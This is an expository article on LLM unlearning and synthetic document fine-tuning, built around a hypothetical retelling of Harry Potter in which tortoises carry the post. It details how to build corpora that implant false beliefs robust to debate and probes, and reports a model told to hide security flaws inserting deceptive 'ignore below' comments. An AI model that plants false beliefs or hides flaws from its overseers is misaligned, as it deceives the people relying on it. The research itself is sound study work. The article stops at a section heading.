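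The model's general ability fell slightly. Its accuracy dropped from 0.577 to 0.557 on HellaSwag, a benchmark of common-sense sentence completion, and from 0.440 to 0.414 on the harder ARC science questions. GPT-4 graded unreliably, so Eldan and Russinovich also checked the final model's completions by hand.

Some completions abandon the story altogether. In one, Ron and Hermione went "to the park to play some basketball". Others keep the story's outline but change the names. The Knight Bus, the books' emergency transport for stranded wizards, became the "Magic Express", and classes on the Dark Arts were available at the "Academy of the Dark Arts". In another completion, the scar moved from Harry's forehead to his hand, which glowed with a faint blue light.

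These completions are weak evidence that the model kept the old world under new names. The prompts mentioned wizards, the Dark Arts and a scar, and a model trained only on other fantasy could easily produce a Magic Express. The training targets are another possible source, since they came from text about a Mystic Academy with magic servants. One prompt described an imposing building run by goblins, which in the books is Gringotts, the wizards' bank. The original model gave about 76% of the probability to "Gr", the first token of the name. After fine-tuning, the most likely token was "Academy", at 25%. The books have no goblin academy, so here fine-tuning seems to have made the model more likely to write about magic academies.

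A prompt that mentioned no magic gave better evidence that some of the original knowledge survived. Asked for famous fictional schools, the model listed "Hogwarts School for Magic" and attributed it to a "Harry Hex" series by Sarah Pinborough. Eldan and Russinovich counted this among a small number of leaks, none of which, in their view, went beyond what a reader could learn from Wikipedia. Microsoft, where both worked, said in a summary of the project that the model resorts to hallucination when it lacks knowledge of the books. Hallucination explains the wrong author, but not why the model put a school called Hogwarts in a series about someone called Harry.

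In *The Boy Who Survived*, Shostack (2024) collected similar answers in about a dozen informal trials. The model correctly defined a "muggle" as a non-magical person in the Harry Potter series, but named Terry Pratchett as the author. It also described a menacing villain called "Voldemar Grunther" from the video game series *The Elder Scrolls*. Of the ten answers Shostack counted, two named Harry Potter outright and two came close. The sample is tiny, and Shostack didn't test the original model on the same prompts. Still, an answer with the right definition and the wrong author suggests that the fine-tuning damaged labels, such as the author's name, more than the content.

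### What remained of the books

*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested the same model much more thoroughly. The forgetting was fairly robust on the familiarity measure. The fine-tuned model scored 77% below the original, and it still scored lower when the prompts were in Spanish or Russian, although the original model also did badly in those languages. Telling the original model to act as if it had never heard of Harry Potter lowered its score too, but by less.

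Lynch and colleagues suspected that the measure was biased towards the method, because a completion needs terms from the books to score highly and the fine-tuning had trained the model to avoid them. They therefore had GPT-4 write trivia questions about the books. The gap between the models was much smaller on questions with two possible answers, and the fine-tuned model did better than the original on short-answer questions. Linear probes on the activations recovered the correct answers to easy questions equally well from both models. The fine-tuning had also lowered the model's familiarity with the related topics of English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films.

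A two-choice question is weak evidence of knowledge because it includes the right answer, which the model only has to recognise. The short-answer result is stronger evidence because the model had to supply the facts itself. It avoided the books' names when continuing a story but could still answer questions about the books. Results this different across tasks indicate a surface edit, even though the familiarity score had dropped almost to zero.

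Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 have mostly confirmed that knowledge can survive unlearning. In *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) retested the same Harry Potter model on 35 questions that either the original or the unlearned version, but not both, had answered correctly. They scored each answer by how far it overlapped with the correct wording, so the scores aren't the share of questions answered correctly. The original model scored 0.97 and the unlearned one 0.57, and other ways of asking raised the lower score to as much as 0.78. The unlearned model still showed plenty of knowledge, even though choosing questions on which the versions disagreed should have made the forgetting look larger. Chen and colleagues also found remaining knowledge after other unlearning methods, in tests about invented authors and real public figures.

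In an older experiment, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) trained small models to write very simple children's stories with particular features, such as a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. The ability came back easily, and probes could still detect it, so the fine-tuning had hidden it rather than deleted it, as with the Harry Potter model. However, writing a plot twist is a skill rather than a fact about one world.

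Researchers now have better terms for these outcomes. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes *behavioural suppression*, where a model stops producing certain outputs under ordinary prompts, from weakened knowledge and from true removal. It classifies most methods that use gradient training, like the Harry Potter procedure, as behavioural suppression. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) objects that most evaluations test whether unlearning worked but not what kind of change produced the result. TRIAGE examines both the model's behaviour and its internals, and compares content the model should forget with closely related content it should keep and with general content. A test that uses an altered story needs the same comparison, with the flight of wild owls as the closely related content.

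The old story may be harder to displace in later models. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 70B, which has ten times as many parameters as the model Eldan and Russinovich altered, generated the first Harry Potter book with a 99.2% match to the published text. Many of the differences were formatting or American spellings. Strong old associations also interfere with edits to real facts. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a smaller Llama model on edits that contradict widely repeated facts, and it answered only 17.86% of questions about related facts correctly. One edit in the benchmarks they examined moves the United Kingdom from Europe to Oceania, which makes it unclear who can win the European football championship. Changing the owls in Harry Potter raises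 a similar problem, because much of what the novels say about letters assumes that owls bring them.

### Removing a world and replacing it

Forgetting the books and learning a retelling have different standards of success. "Harry's letter came by post" is a perfect answer from a model that has forgotten the books, but a wrong one from a model that has learned the retelling, in which the letter comes by tortoise. Wilkens notes that experiments on alternative literary histories need a model that writes as though the missing knowledge were really absent, and that suppressing references to it doesn't achieve this. To learn a retelling, a model instead has to produce particular new answers about how the letter travels and when it arrives.

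However, the model doesn't have to forget the owls. A person can read both versions and keep them apart, and ideally a model would too. The knowledge Lynch and colleagues found would therefore not count against a model in the tortoise test unless it appeared in answers about the retelling. It shows only that the model could still give the old answers by mistake.

If a researcher changes "owl" to "tortoise" throughout the novels and alters nothing else, the training text will describe a hundred tortoises swooping into the Great Hall. A model that then writes about swooping tortoises has learned the text correctly. On most accounts of fictional truth, the tortoises in that story can fly, because the text describes them flying. "Tortoise" has become another word for a post owl, so the retelling doesn't describe a world with slow post.

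Eldan and Russinovich saw the same difficulty in a different form. They considered replacing the model's internal representation of the word "Harry" with that of a name like "Jon", but rejected the idea because the model would have forgotten nothing. Anyone could swap the names in the prompt and swap them back in the answer. They wanted to break the link between Harry and magic, which required changing some of the linked terms and keeping others.

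Their objection suggests a check for mere renaming. Let σ be the operation that replaces "owl" with "tortoise" in a text, and let q be a question about the original story. The model has only renamed the owls if, for every such question,

new answer to σ(q) = σ(old answer to q)

Suppose q is "How does an owl get into the Great Hall?" and the old answer is "An owl flies in through a window." If the new answer is "A tortoise flies in through a window", the equation holds and only the name has changed. After a real update, the equation should fail on consequence questions like this one and still hold on control questions. How fluently the model uses the new names doesn't affect this check. Scoring that looks only for the books' own terms can't distinguish a renamed answer from an updated one. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025), a study of knowledge leaking from unlearned models, scores an invented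 "Temporal Tome" as no knowledge of the books. That suits a test of forgetting, but the tome could be a Time-Turner under a new name.

Names also affect how well a model can recall a story. Jiang and Ferraro (2026), in *Beyond Math*, gave GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 short passages from well-known television series, films and novels. The models identified the source of 94–98% of the passages. This fell to 52–58% when the characters were given other names from the same culture, and to 24–40% when the names came from a different culture. Across six tasks about understanding characters, renaming cut the models' accuracy by up to about 45%, while human accuracy changed by no more than 2.2 percentage points.

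These changes were made in the prompt, not the weights, but they concern familiar fiction directly. The results suggest that a low familiarity score after renaming may mean only that the model has lost the names it uses to retrieve the story. The models could still identify more than half of the passages when the new names came from the same culture, so the original is often still recognisable.

*Cross-lingual Cross-temporal Summarization* (2023) includes a small test with an altered fairy tale. In the original, a brother and sister escape from a water nymph by throwing a comb and brushes behind them as obstacles, and the nymph goes home to fetch an axe. The researchers replaced the comb and brushes with pineapples and durians, and the axe with a butcher's knife. They then gave a model the altered text in its prompt and had it write a summary. The summary kept the new obstacles and described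 them as fruit "with spiky exteriors", which helps to explain why they would slow anyone down. But in the summary, the nymph still goes home for an axe. The model may have been recalling the original tale, or it may have confused the knife with a blunt axe that the boy uses earlier in the story, and a single summary isn't enough to tell which.

Teaching a model that tortoises deliver the post therefore requires rewriting the surrounding sentences as well as replacing the word. The tortoises have to plod into the hall, and letters can no longer arrive overnight. Varied text may also work better than an edited copy of the novels. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) found that machine-written textbook chapters about Harry Potter were more effective than excerpts from the novels at removing a model's knowledge of the books, and that the chapters worked best when the researchers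 took extra steps to vary them. The study tested forgetting, but its result is a reason to try synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which trains the model on many different documents that all treat the changed world as true.

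## Training on documents from a described world

In synthetic document fine-tuning, a researcher describes the changed world, has one language model write thousands of documents based on the description, and fine-tunes another model on them. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and reports tests on several models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines in much more detail how broadly models apply the new facts and how well those facts withstand challenges. Both groups implanted false claims about the real world, such as a wrong law of gravity, so their results apply to an altered story only by analogy.

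Both groups also write about what a model "believes". Wang and colleagues use the word loosely, to mean behaviour that is consistent with a fact across many contexts. This meaning is close to integration, but it doesn't require unrelated answers to stay the same.

### From a description to a corpus

The universe context is usually several paragraphs long. One used by Slocum and colleagues describes "Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring", an invented tendency of traders to place orders at prices related to Fibonacci numbers. It includes a discoverer, a brain-imaging study at Stanford and a Swiss hedge fund that improved its predictions by 23%. Details in a universe context make the claim easier to accept and settle questions the claim leaves open, such as whether a year on Earth stays the same length if gravity follows a different law.

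A language model condenses the universe context into a set of key facts. For each key fact, it then works through four steps:

1. It lists types of document that might mention the fact, such as news articles or textbooks.
2. It turns each type into several specific ideas.
3. It writes several documents for each idea.
4. It criticises and rewrites each document, removing contradictions and leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]".

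Wang and colleagues first reported that the rewriting step made a large difference. They later found that, because of a bug, the model that wrote the drafts had never received the universe context, so some drafts contradicted it. After they fixed the bug, rewriting helped only modestly. Slocum and colleagues found that a second round of rewriting gave no benefit or did slight harm.

A typical corpus has 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens. Slocum and colleagues spent about $80 per fact to generate such a corpus. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) give a more explicit method for varying the documents. They combine eighteen document types, six registers, three lengths and four stances towards the fact (stating it, assuming it as background, mentioning it in passing or elaborating on it). From the 1,296 possible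 combinations, they aimed to generate 500 documents per fact.

### A corpus for the tortoise post

The universe context for the retelling might say that wizards send letters by tortoise, that Hogwarts keeps its post tortoises in a heated house beside the greenhouses, and that magic lets a tortoise find any witch or wizard by name. It would add that they are otherwise ordinary tortoises. That sentence rules out flight and unusual speed without mentioning either. The corpus could then include documents like these:

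| Document | Stance | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Scene from the retelling | Mentions it in passing | Harry unties a letter from a tortoise's shell while Ron looks for the marmalade |
| Notice from the school caretaker | Assumes it | Pupils must stop painting the post tortoises |
| Price list from a wizarding pet shop | Assumes it | Lettuce, shell wax and leather letter pouches |
| Study guide | States it | Tortoises carry the post in this version, and owls do in the original |
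| Reader's review | Elaborates on it | Praise for the chapter in which Harry chooses his tortoise |

The caretaker's notice is a document from inside the story, while the study guide is about the book. The model seems to need both kinds to use the change within the story while still treating the story as fiction.

The model that writes the documents has already learned that tortoises are slow, so it will probably fill the corpus with jokes about tortoises delivering letters late. The researcher should therefore choose the test questions first, then remove every document that gives away an answer and every document that contradicts one, such as a document in which a letter leaves London on Monday and arrives on Tuesday. Training a second model on a corpus that keeps the jokes would provide a useful comparison. If only that model answers that the post is late, the model trained without the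 jokes has not made the inference.

Simpler faults can also spoil a corpus. A commenter on Apollo Research's *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* describes documents that kept breaking off mid-sentence after 200 to 300 words because a setting forced the output into a particular data format.

### The training itself

Training on thousands of documents about one subject leads the model to bring it up elsewhere. For example, a model trained on false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, might mention the drug when someone asks for advice on a career in healthcare policy. Slocum and colleagues reduced this tendency in two ways. They mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages, and they put the same short tag in front of every synthetic document but left the tag out of the training loss:

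L = −Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and mₜ is 0 for the tokens of the tag and 1 for all others. The model still reads the tag, so it learns that documents about Relyvrio follow it and is less likely to raise the subject without it. The models learned the fact about as well as before, though they still mentioned Relyvrio somewhat more often than the original model did. In the tortoise test, this side effect would appear in control answers, for example if the model put a tortoise in every scene at Hogwarts.

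Slocum and colleagues trained with LoRA, usually at rank 64 and with one pass through the documents. At rank 1, the smallest possible, one pass worked much worse, but ten passes again gave strong results, so a small edit need not be shallow. Wang and colleagues got better results on their least plausible facts by training all the weights.

### Which properties of the documents mattered

To find out what makes a corpus work, Slocum and colleagues had Claude repair one kind of fault at a time in documents with contradictions, vague references and obvious signs of machine writing. Removing contradictions and stating the false fact more directly both helped substantially, while making the documents more realistic helped much less. Whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none made no difference, but replacing technical language with everyday language weakened some results.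 Even a notice at the top of each document saying that it was false reduced belief only in the least plausible facts. In documents from an altered fictional world, contradictions could therefore do more harm than a lack of realism.

The experiment on variety is the most relevant to distinguishing a surface edit from integration. Slocum and colleagues kept the corpus at 40,000 documents and changed how many different prompts they used to generate it. At the low end, the documents were only paraphrases of the universe context. Models trained on paraphrases did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse on tasks that required them to apply the fact. Direct questions did not reveal this large difference in how far the change had spread. That may explain why Wang and colleagues found paraphrases about as good as documents on their strictest measure,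 in which they asked the model outright which of two accounts was true.

Slocum and colleagues conclude that varied documents force the model to integrate the fact with what it already knows. Another possible explanation is that varied documents cover more of the topics in the test questions. Testing the model on topics that appear in none of the documents would distinguish between these explanations.

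Models usually started to give the false answers after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. The seven Harry Potter novels have roughly a million words, so a single retelling would be near the bottom of this range, and all of it would be one type of document. Repeating documents could make up for having fewer of them when the fact was plausible, but this worked less well for the false claim that programmers routinely skip code below a comment saying "ignore below". With the same amount of training but only 2,000 distinct documents, belief in that claim fell from 80% to 50%.

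### Twenty-four false facts

In their main experiments, Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the facts by how strongly each conflicted with what the model had already learned. The knowledge cutoff in the table is the date when the model's original training text ends.

| Class | Number | Example | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
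| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic knowledge |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Specialist knowledge |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 | Some news reports |
| After the cutoff | 5 | An uprising against Syria's Assad regime failed in December 2024 | None |

The researchers compared SDF with prompting and mechanistic editing. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) for each fact and used the most effective one. For mechanistic editing, they used AlphaEdit, which alters selected weights to change a single association, such as making Rome the capital of France. AlphaEdit needs short, simple statements, so they had to break each universe context into single sentences. "The amendment passed by 52%–48%"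 doesn't identify the amendment, but adding enough context makes the edit less precise. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, and making many more edits per fact didn't help. A new postal system would probably cause similar trouble, because its parts make sense only together.

### Applying the implanted fact

The researchers used three kinds of task to test whether the models applied the facts. One of the egregious facts was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A *downstream task* might be to write code that controls a smart oven. A question about *causal implications* might concern safety rules in a commercial bakery. A *Fermi estimate*, a rough calculation from a chain of assumptions, might be of the bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. Another Claude model judged whether each answer fitted the implanted fact or the true one, and the researchers left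 out answers that did not clearly fit either.

Both SDF and prompting produced high rates of answers consistent with the implanted facts, although the egregious facts were less effective in downstream tasks. Some effects extended to distantly related questions. After training on the inverse-cube law, for example, a model changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Results for events after the cutoff are harder to interpret because the true events were surprising, so the unmodified model already tended to favour the false versions.

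When scoring Fermi estimates, the judge looks for specific details from the false account, so an answer can pass by repeating those details without drawing any inference from them. In one example, three models estimated the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance in the northeastern United States. The SDF model cited the invented Fibonacci research and estimated $66 million. The prompted model also cited it but estimated $23 million, almost the same as the $23.4 million from the mechanistically edited model, which did not cite it. Single answers vary too much to show how the models differ on average. Still, a judge of the tortoise test should check whether the letter arrives late, and give no credit for merely mentioning that a tortoise carries it.

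### Holding up under pressure

Slocum and colleagues then challenged the implanted facts in three ways. They told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a passage based on the implanted fact, and had Claude argue against the fact over four turns of conversation. The SDF models mostly kept to the implanted facts, except for some of the egregious ones, while the prompted models often gave them up. For example, Kansas voters actually rejected the abortion amendment, but after the warning about false training, the SDF model still answered that it had passed by 52% to 48%. The prompted model immediately gave the true result.

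Longer reasoning made little difference either. The researchers implanted six of the facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason in text before answering, and encouraged it to look for contradictions. Up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning produced no consistent drop in belief, and the model switched between the implanted fact and the true one in at most 10% of cases. In one answer, it noted that 350°F was common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F.

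Outside evidence had more effect. When a simulated web search returned the true account, the SDF models often adopted it. But a search result with the false account influenced the unmodified model about as strongly, so the effect may mostly reflect how readily models accept search results.

The gravity example shows how much the form of a question can matter. Under the true law, doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force between them to a quarter. Under the implanted law,

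F = Gm₁m₂ / r³

it cuts the force to an eighth. The fine-tuned model solved physics problems with the implanted law, but when the researchers asked it to criticise a passage containing that law, it correctly identified the law as false. Wang and colleagues saw much the same in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used the cubic law in a physics problem but recognised the true one when it read both accounts side by side. They also found that a fact can guide a model's actions even if the model rejects it on reflection. After training on the "ignore below" claim, a model with instructions to hide security flaws in code sometimes put such comments in its code, even though it almost never judged the claim to be true when comparing it with the facts.

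A model trained on the tortoise corpus could likewise write good scenes with late letters but mark the tortoises as a mistake when proofreading a summary. That correction would be right if the summary were of the original novels, so it counts as a failure only if the instructions specify that the summary is of the retelling.

### What truth probes found

A *truth probe* is a linear probe that separates true statements from false ones. Slocum and colleagues trained one on 200 simple statements that categorize real things, for example an airline as a company, and then applied it to the implanted facts. A fact passed only if the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false. Facts implanted by SDF, except the most egregious, passed at high rates, but so did facts supplied in a prompt. Since models often abandoned prompted facts in debate, passing this probe is weak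 evidence of a deep change.

The *adversarial probe* is stricter because its training data includes implanted facts with their correct labels. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of these facts, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each fact. They included implanted true facts so that the probe could not succeed just by detecting traces of synthetic documents. Slocum and colleagues explain in their summary that if the probe still identifies the false facts, this suggests the model retains some information about which facts are real. The probe identified most of the false facts but failed to identify all five from after the cutoff and three of the five from before it.

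The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many simpler features, to see what the probe relied on. One feature that pushed the probe towards "false" responds to fanciful hypotheticals, such as how much helium it would take to lift an elephant, so the implanted facts may partly resemble hypotheticals inside the model. Other features respond to whether something is normal or conventional. The synthetic documents use words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages, so some of the difference may come from their style.

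Resembling a hypothetical is a defect in a false fact that is supposed to pass as real, but it could be an advantage for the tortoise post, because the post's claim is supposed to hold only in a story. The tortoise claim is better compared with unchanged facts about the same story. If the model represents Harry's scar as part of the story but the tortoises as a thought experiment, it hasn't fully added the tortoises to that world.

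*What happens when you train models on false facts* used probes to measure neighbouring beliefs after SDF. In a 3-billion-parameter model, related beliefs consistently changed in the expected direction, but control beliefs that should have stayed the same also changed. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the control beliefs were better preserved, but the related beliefs didn't always change much. Neither result fully meets the definition of integration.

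### Models that only play along

An independent replication cast doubt on the measures Wang and colleagues used: a four-option question about details of the false account, a choice between a true and a false answer, an open question, and a comparison of full descriptions of both accounts. The replication fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 10,000 documents containing a false claim about honey and got scores close to the original ones.

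It then tested the unmodified model with the honey claim in its system prompt and ten examples of playing along with absurd claims, such as that the Pacific Ocean is smaller than Lake Superior. This prompted model scored higher than the fine-tuned one on all four measures. The unmodified model did even better when told directly to pretend, scoring 100% on every measure and staying at or near 100% when extra prompts pushed it towards the truth. Pretending doesn't change what a model stores, so high scores on these measures can't establish that fine-tuning has changed a belief.

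Slocum and colleagues tested this explanation too. Their pretending model also did well on direct questions, but it did poorly when they told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. This doesn't quite match the replication, perhaps because the instructions to pretend differed. A more convincing test used situations in which a wrong answer would cause real harm, which gives a model a reason to stop pretending. In these situations, the pretending model gave far fewer false answers than the SDF model on subtle facts and events before the cutoff. The replication included a similar test with the claim that bleach is a good sports drink, but the result was hard to interpret because the fine-tuned model seemed to have learned the claim poorly.

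Slocum and colleagues also trained a model on conversations that explicitly told it to pretend, and the false belief disappeared once they removed that instruction. Ordinary SDF must therefore do something other than teach the model to pretend on request. Still, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) considers role-play and sensitivity to context unsolved problems for SDF, and points out that checking an implanted belief is no easier than checking any other.

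The objection is weaker for an altered story. People who read about the tortoise post are supposed to go along with the premise, and a prompted model that does so perfectly provides the in-context baseline. But the four measures still consist mostly of questions about the fact itself, which a model could answer correctly after a surface edit.

Sutradhar and Roger have since blurred the distinction between prompting and training. They fine-tuned a single model on documents about thousands of false facts, putting the relevant fact in the prompt before each document. The model then tended to treat a new fact in its prompt as its own knowledge. On simple questions, the share of answers that followed an unfamiliar fact without citing the prompt as its source rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Models trained with ordinary SDF on a single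 fact still kept to it more reliably when a user pushed back.

### Training the model to tell the difference

Wang and colleagues suggest a stricter test, which is to fine-tune the model to tell implanted facts from true ones. For example, a researcher could implant 100 false facts, use 50 of them, along with true facts, to train the model to label statements as true or false, and test it on the other 50. If it does no better than chance, it probably has no general way of recognising what the researcher implanted. If it does well, some trace of the difference remains, even if the model never mentioned it before. Because training encourages the model to use whatever information it has, the researcher doesn't have to find the right question. The adversarial probes apply a similar standard to the activations, and most implanted facts failed it.

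For fiction, this standard is too strict, because a model that keeps the novels and the retelling apart should be able to tell which details are new. A fairer test would use a retelling with many changes. The researcher would train the model to label half of the changed details as belonging to the original or the retelling, then test it on the other half. Success would be a good sign that the model keeps the two apart.

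### How plausible is a tortoise with a letter?

SDF works best on plausible facts, so it matters how plausible the tortoises are. Before training, Slocum and colleagues measured the probability that the model gave to the false option in two-choice questions. This probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in success between facts on most measures (r² near 0.6). The model's own ratings of each fact's plausibility predicted success less well.

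By that measure, "tortoises carry the post in the Harry Potter novels" is probably egregious, because an unmodified model should be almost certain that owls do. The most similar of the 24 facts may be the claim that New Zealand has a third main island, with 650,000 residents and a capital called Meridian. It is also in the egregious class, and it contradicts a great many texts but breaks no law of nature. A model trained on this version of the tortoise claim might behave like the one trained on cubic gravity, using the tortoises in stories but rejecting them when someone asks directly.

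"Tortoises carry the post in this retelling" is much more plausible. The model has read nothing about the retelling, so the claim resembles claims about events after the knowledge cutoff, which the adversarial probe could not detect at all. But a claim that is easy to learn may also change less of the model's other knowledge, because the model could store it as a separate fact about an unfamiliar book, without connecting it to what it has learned about Hogwarts. To prevent this, the documents should mention the tortoises along with many unchanged details, such as Harry's scar and the school houses.

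The other creatures fall into different classes. The vennick, the invented burrowing animal, contradicts nothing the model has learned about real animals, though it still has to displace the owls. Flightless owls are clearly in the egregious class because they conflict with both the novels and basic knowledge of birds. Sutradhar and Roger included fictional characters among the 31 subject areas of their false facts, so their evidence is partly about fiction, but they report results by plausibility class rather than by subject. Before generating any documents, a researcher can estimate the difficulty of each change by asking the unmodified model the two-choice question twice, once about the novels and once about the retelling.

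## Asking for consequences the training text never stated

A model trained on the tortoise corpus will probably name the right animal when asked what brings Harry's letters, but it may still fail to use that fact. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) ran nearly 4,000 fine-tuning experiments on Google's Gemini 1.5 models. Models that could state a new fact when asked directly were generally poor at using it in multi-step reasoning, even after training on similar problems. Some of the facts concerned invented things, such as a nonexistent species of comb jelly, but none altered a familiar story. The rest of the evidence comes from invented news, false facts and corrected facts about the real world, rather than from familiar fiction.

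### Building the questions

A good set of questions starts close to the training text and moves away from it.

| Type | Question about the retelling | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Which animal carries wizards' letters? | A tortoise |
| Reworded | Harry finds an envelope strapped to a visitor's back. What is the visitor? | A tortoise |
| Reversed | What work do tortoises do for wizards? | They carry the post |
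| One-step consequence | Does Harry need to open a window to let a letter in? | No |
| Several-step consequence | A wizard in London sails for America tonight. Can a friend at Hogwarts say goodbye by post? | No |
| Near control | Can a pupil leave London this morning and reach Hogwarts by dinner? | Yes, by train |
| Distant control | Which school house is Harry in? | Gryffindor |

The number of steps is the number of other facts the model has to combine with the trained one. For the window, it needs only the fact that tortoises don't fly. For the goodbye, it needs the speed of a tortoise, the distance to London and the time of sailing.

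The near control works best as one of a pair of questions. For example, a letter that leaves London this morning can't reach Hogwarts by dinner, but a pupil on the Hogwarts Express can. A model that answers no to both questions may have learned only that everything at Hogwarts is slow, so the researcher should credit its answer about the letter only if it also answers correctly about the pupil.

The reversed question is included because of the *reversal curse*, a failure already seen in models that learn who someone's mother is but can't name her son. Zhao and colleagues think the curse helps to explain why their models reasoned badly with new facts. It matters less for a large, varied corpus, in which some documents start from the post and others from the tortoises. A model trained on both kinds could answer the reversed question correctly by recall alone.

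Since the ripple-effect tests of 2023, researchers who edit single facts have used reworded questions, multi-step questions and control questions, but those tests mostly replace one name with another. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Memorization vs. Reasoning*, distinguish such substitutions from *contextual rewrites*, which change a whole situation and have further effects. In one example, a model learns that the clothing chain H&M has left Russia but still recommends its shops to someone in Moscow. Replacing owls with tortoises should have further effects, as a contextual rewrite does, even though it looks like a substitution in the text.

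Each question needs to be tested before any training. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, had a language model answer every question twice, once without the relevant document and once with it in the prompt. They measured accuracy only on questions that the model couldn't answer without the document. If the story is familiar, the model's answer without the document should also match the original story, such as an open window for the owl. Li and Goyal similarly kept an invented update only if the models they planned to train accepted the old fact as true and rejected the new one, which removed about 30% of the candidates.

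Language models may be poor at writing the questions. Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, tried using OpenAI's o1 and o3, but the questions often contained hidden clues or made no sense without the news item they were about. For example, "Why does the post take so long?" would reveal that the post is slow. Park and colleagues wrote almost all of their questions by hand. Most include a wrong option that a model is likely to choose if it hasn't learned the news. The models tested answered each question five times, with the options in random order.

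### Keeping the answers out of the training text

Documents that reveal a tested consequence can be hard to find. Searching for words like "late" and "weeks" can help, but it would miss a scene in which Harry, whose birthday is in July, opens his birthday cards in October. The researcher can write each tested consequence as a sentence and use an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, to find the documents closest to it in meaning. Someone then has to read those documents.

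To check whether a training document reveals the answer, the researcher can replace every "tortoise" with "courier" and give the document to someone who hasn't seen the retelling. That reader can't tell how fast the post is from "Harry untied the letter from the courier's back", but can from "The courier came in with last month's newspaper", so the researcher should remove the document containing the second sentence. Two documents can also reveal an answer together, if one contains the date on a letter and the other the day it arrived.

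A model can even improve on questions about facts that appear nowhere in its training text. For FictionalQA, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o invent events and describe them in the style of news articles, social media posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blogs. They trained several models on mixtures of 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text. In one experiment, they left out every document about a third of the events, then gave the model four-choice questions about all of them. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

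| Questions about | Number | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training text | 1,984 | 31.9% | 45.3% |
| Events left out of it | 1,052 | 30.5% | 43.4% |

Accuracy rose by 13.4 points on events the model had read about and by 12.9 points on events it had not. Training on web text alone did not produce this improvement, so the invented documents must have caused it, but mostly not by teaching the model the facts it was tested on.

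One question about an omitted event was who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper" phenomenon, with the options "tie", "Western and Eastern", "acoustic engineering and psychological principles" and "Thomas Bright". The model ranked "tie" first before training and "Thomas Bright" first afterwards. It could have learned from the other documents that the answer to a question like this is usually a person's name. Kirchenbauer and colleagues looked for shared names and words that might explain which omitted questions improved, but found no clear link. They conclude that the model was mainly learning general patterns in the corpus rather than separate facts.

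Faulty answer options probably made the effect larger. "Western and Eastern" was an option in nearly a third of the questions, and some questions had two nearly identical answers. The questions also tested facts stated in the documents, not their consequences. The events were invented, but the researchers deliberately avoided fantasy and didn't change any known story. Still, the result is a serious concern for the tortoise test, because all the documents in a synthetic corpus come from the same kind of process and tend to resemble each other.

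The experiment needs a control: a second corpus, written in the same way and about the same characters, in which owls still carry the post. If a model trained on that corpus also does better on the tortoise questions, its improvement comes from the style of the documents or from flaws in the questions. Only the difference between the two models' scores is evidence that replacing owls with tortoises had an effect.

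### The normalised gain

Raw accuracy after fine-tuning is hard to interpret. A score of 50% on consequence questions would be impressive if the model could score only 55% with the changed facts in front of it, but less so if it could score 95%. The *normalised gain* takes this into account:

g = (after − before) / (prompted − before)

"Before" is the original model's score, "after" is the fine-tuned model's score, and "prompted" is the original model's score with the changed facts in its prompt. Suppose a model answers 12% of the consequence questions correctly before training, 88% with the facts in the prompt, and 50% after fine-tuning without them. Then

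g = (50 − 12) / (88 − 12) = 38 / 76 = 0.5

Fine-tuning produced half the improvement that the prompt did, which is a gain of 0.5. A gain of 0 means that fine-tuning added nothing, and a gain of 1 means that it worked as well as the prompt. Park and colleagues report a similar quantity, the "performance gap recovered".

Errors in the scores carry over to the gain. On 100 questions, a score of 50% has a standard error of 5 points. Dividing by 76 gives a standard error of about 0.07 for the gain, so the true gain could easily be 0.4 or 0.6, even before counting the errors in the other two scores. If the prompted score were only 20%, the same 5 points would be more than half of the range, and the gain would be almost meaningless. A prompted score that low would suggest that the questions are too hard for the model or that the answer key is wrong.

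### How fine-tuning compares with the prompt

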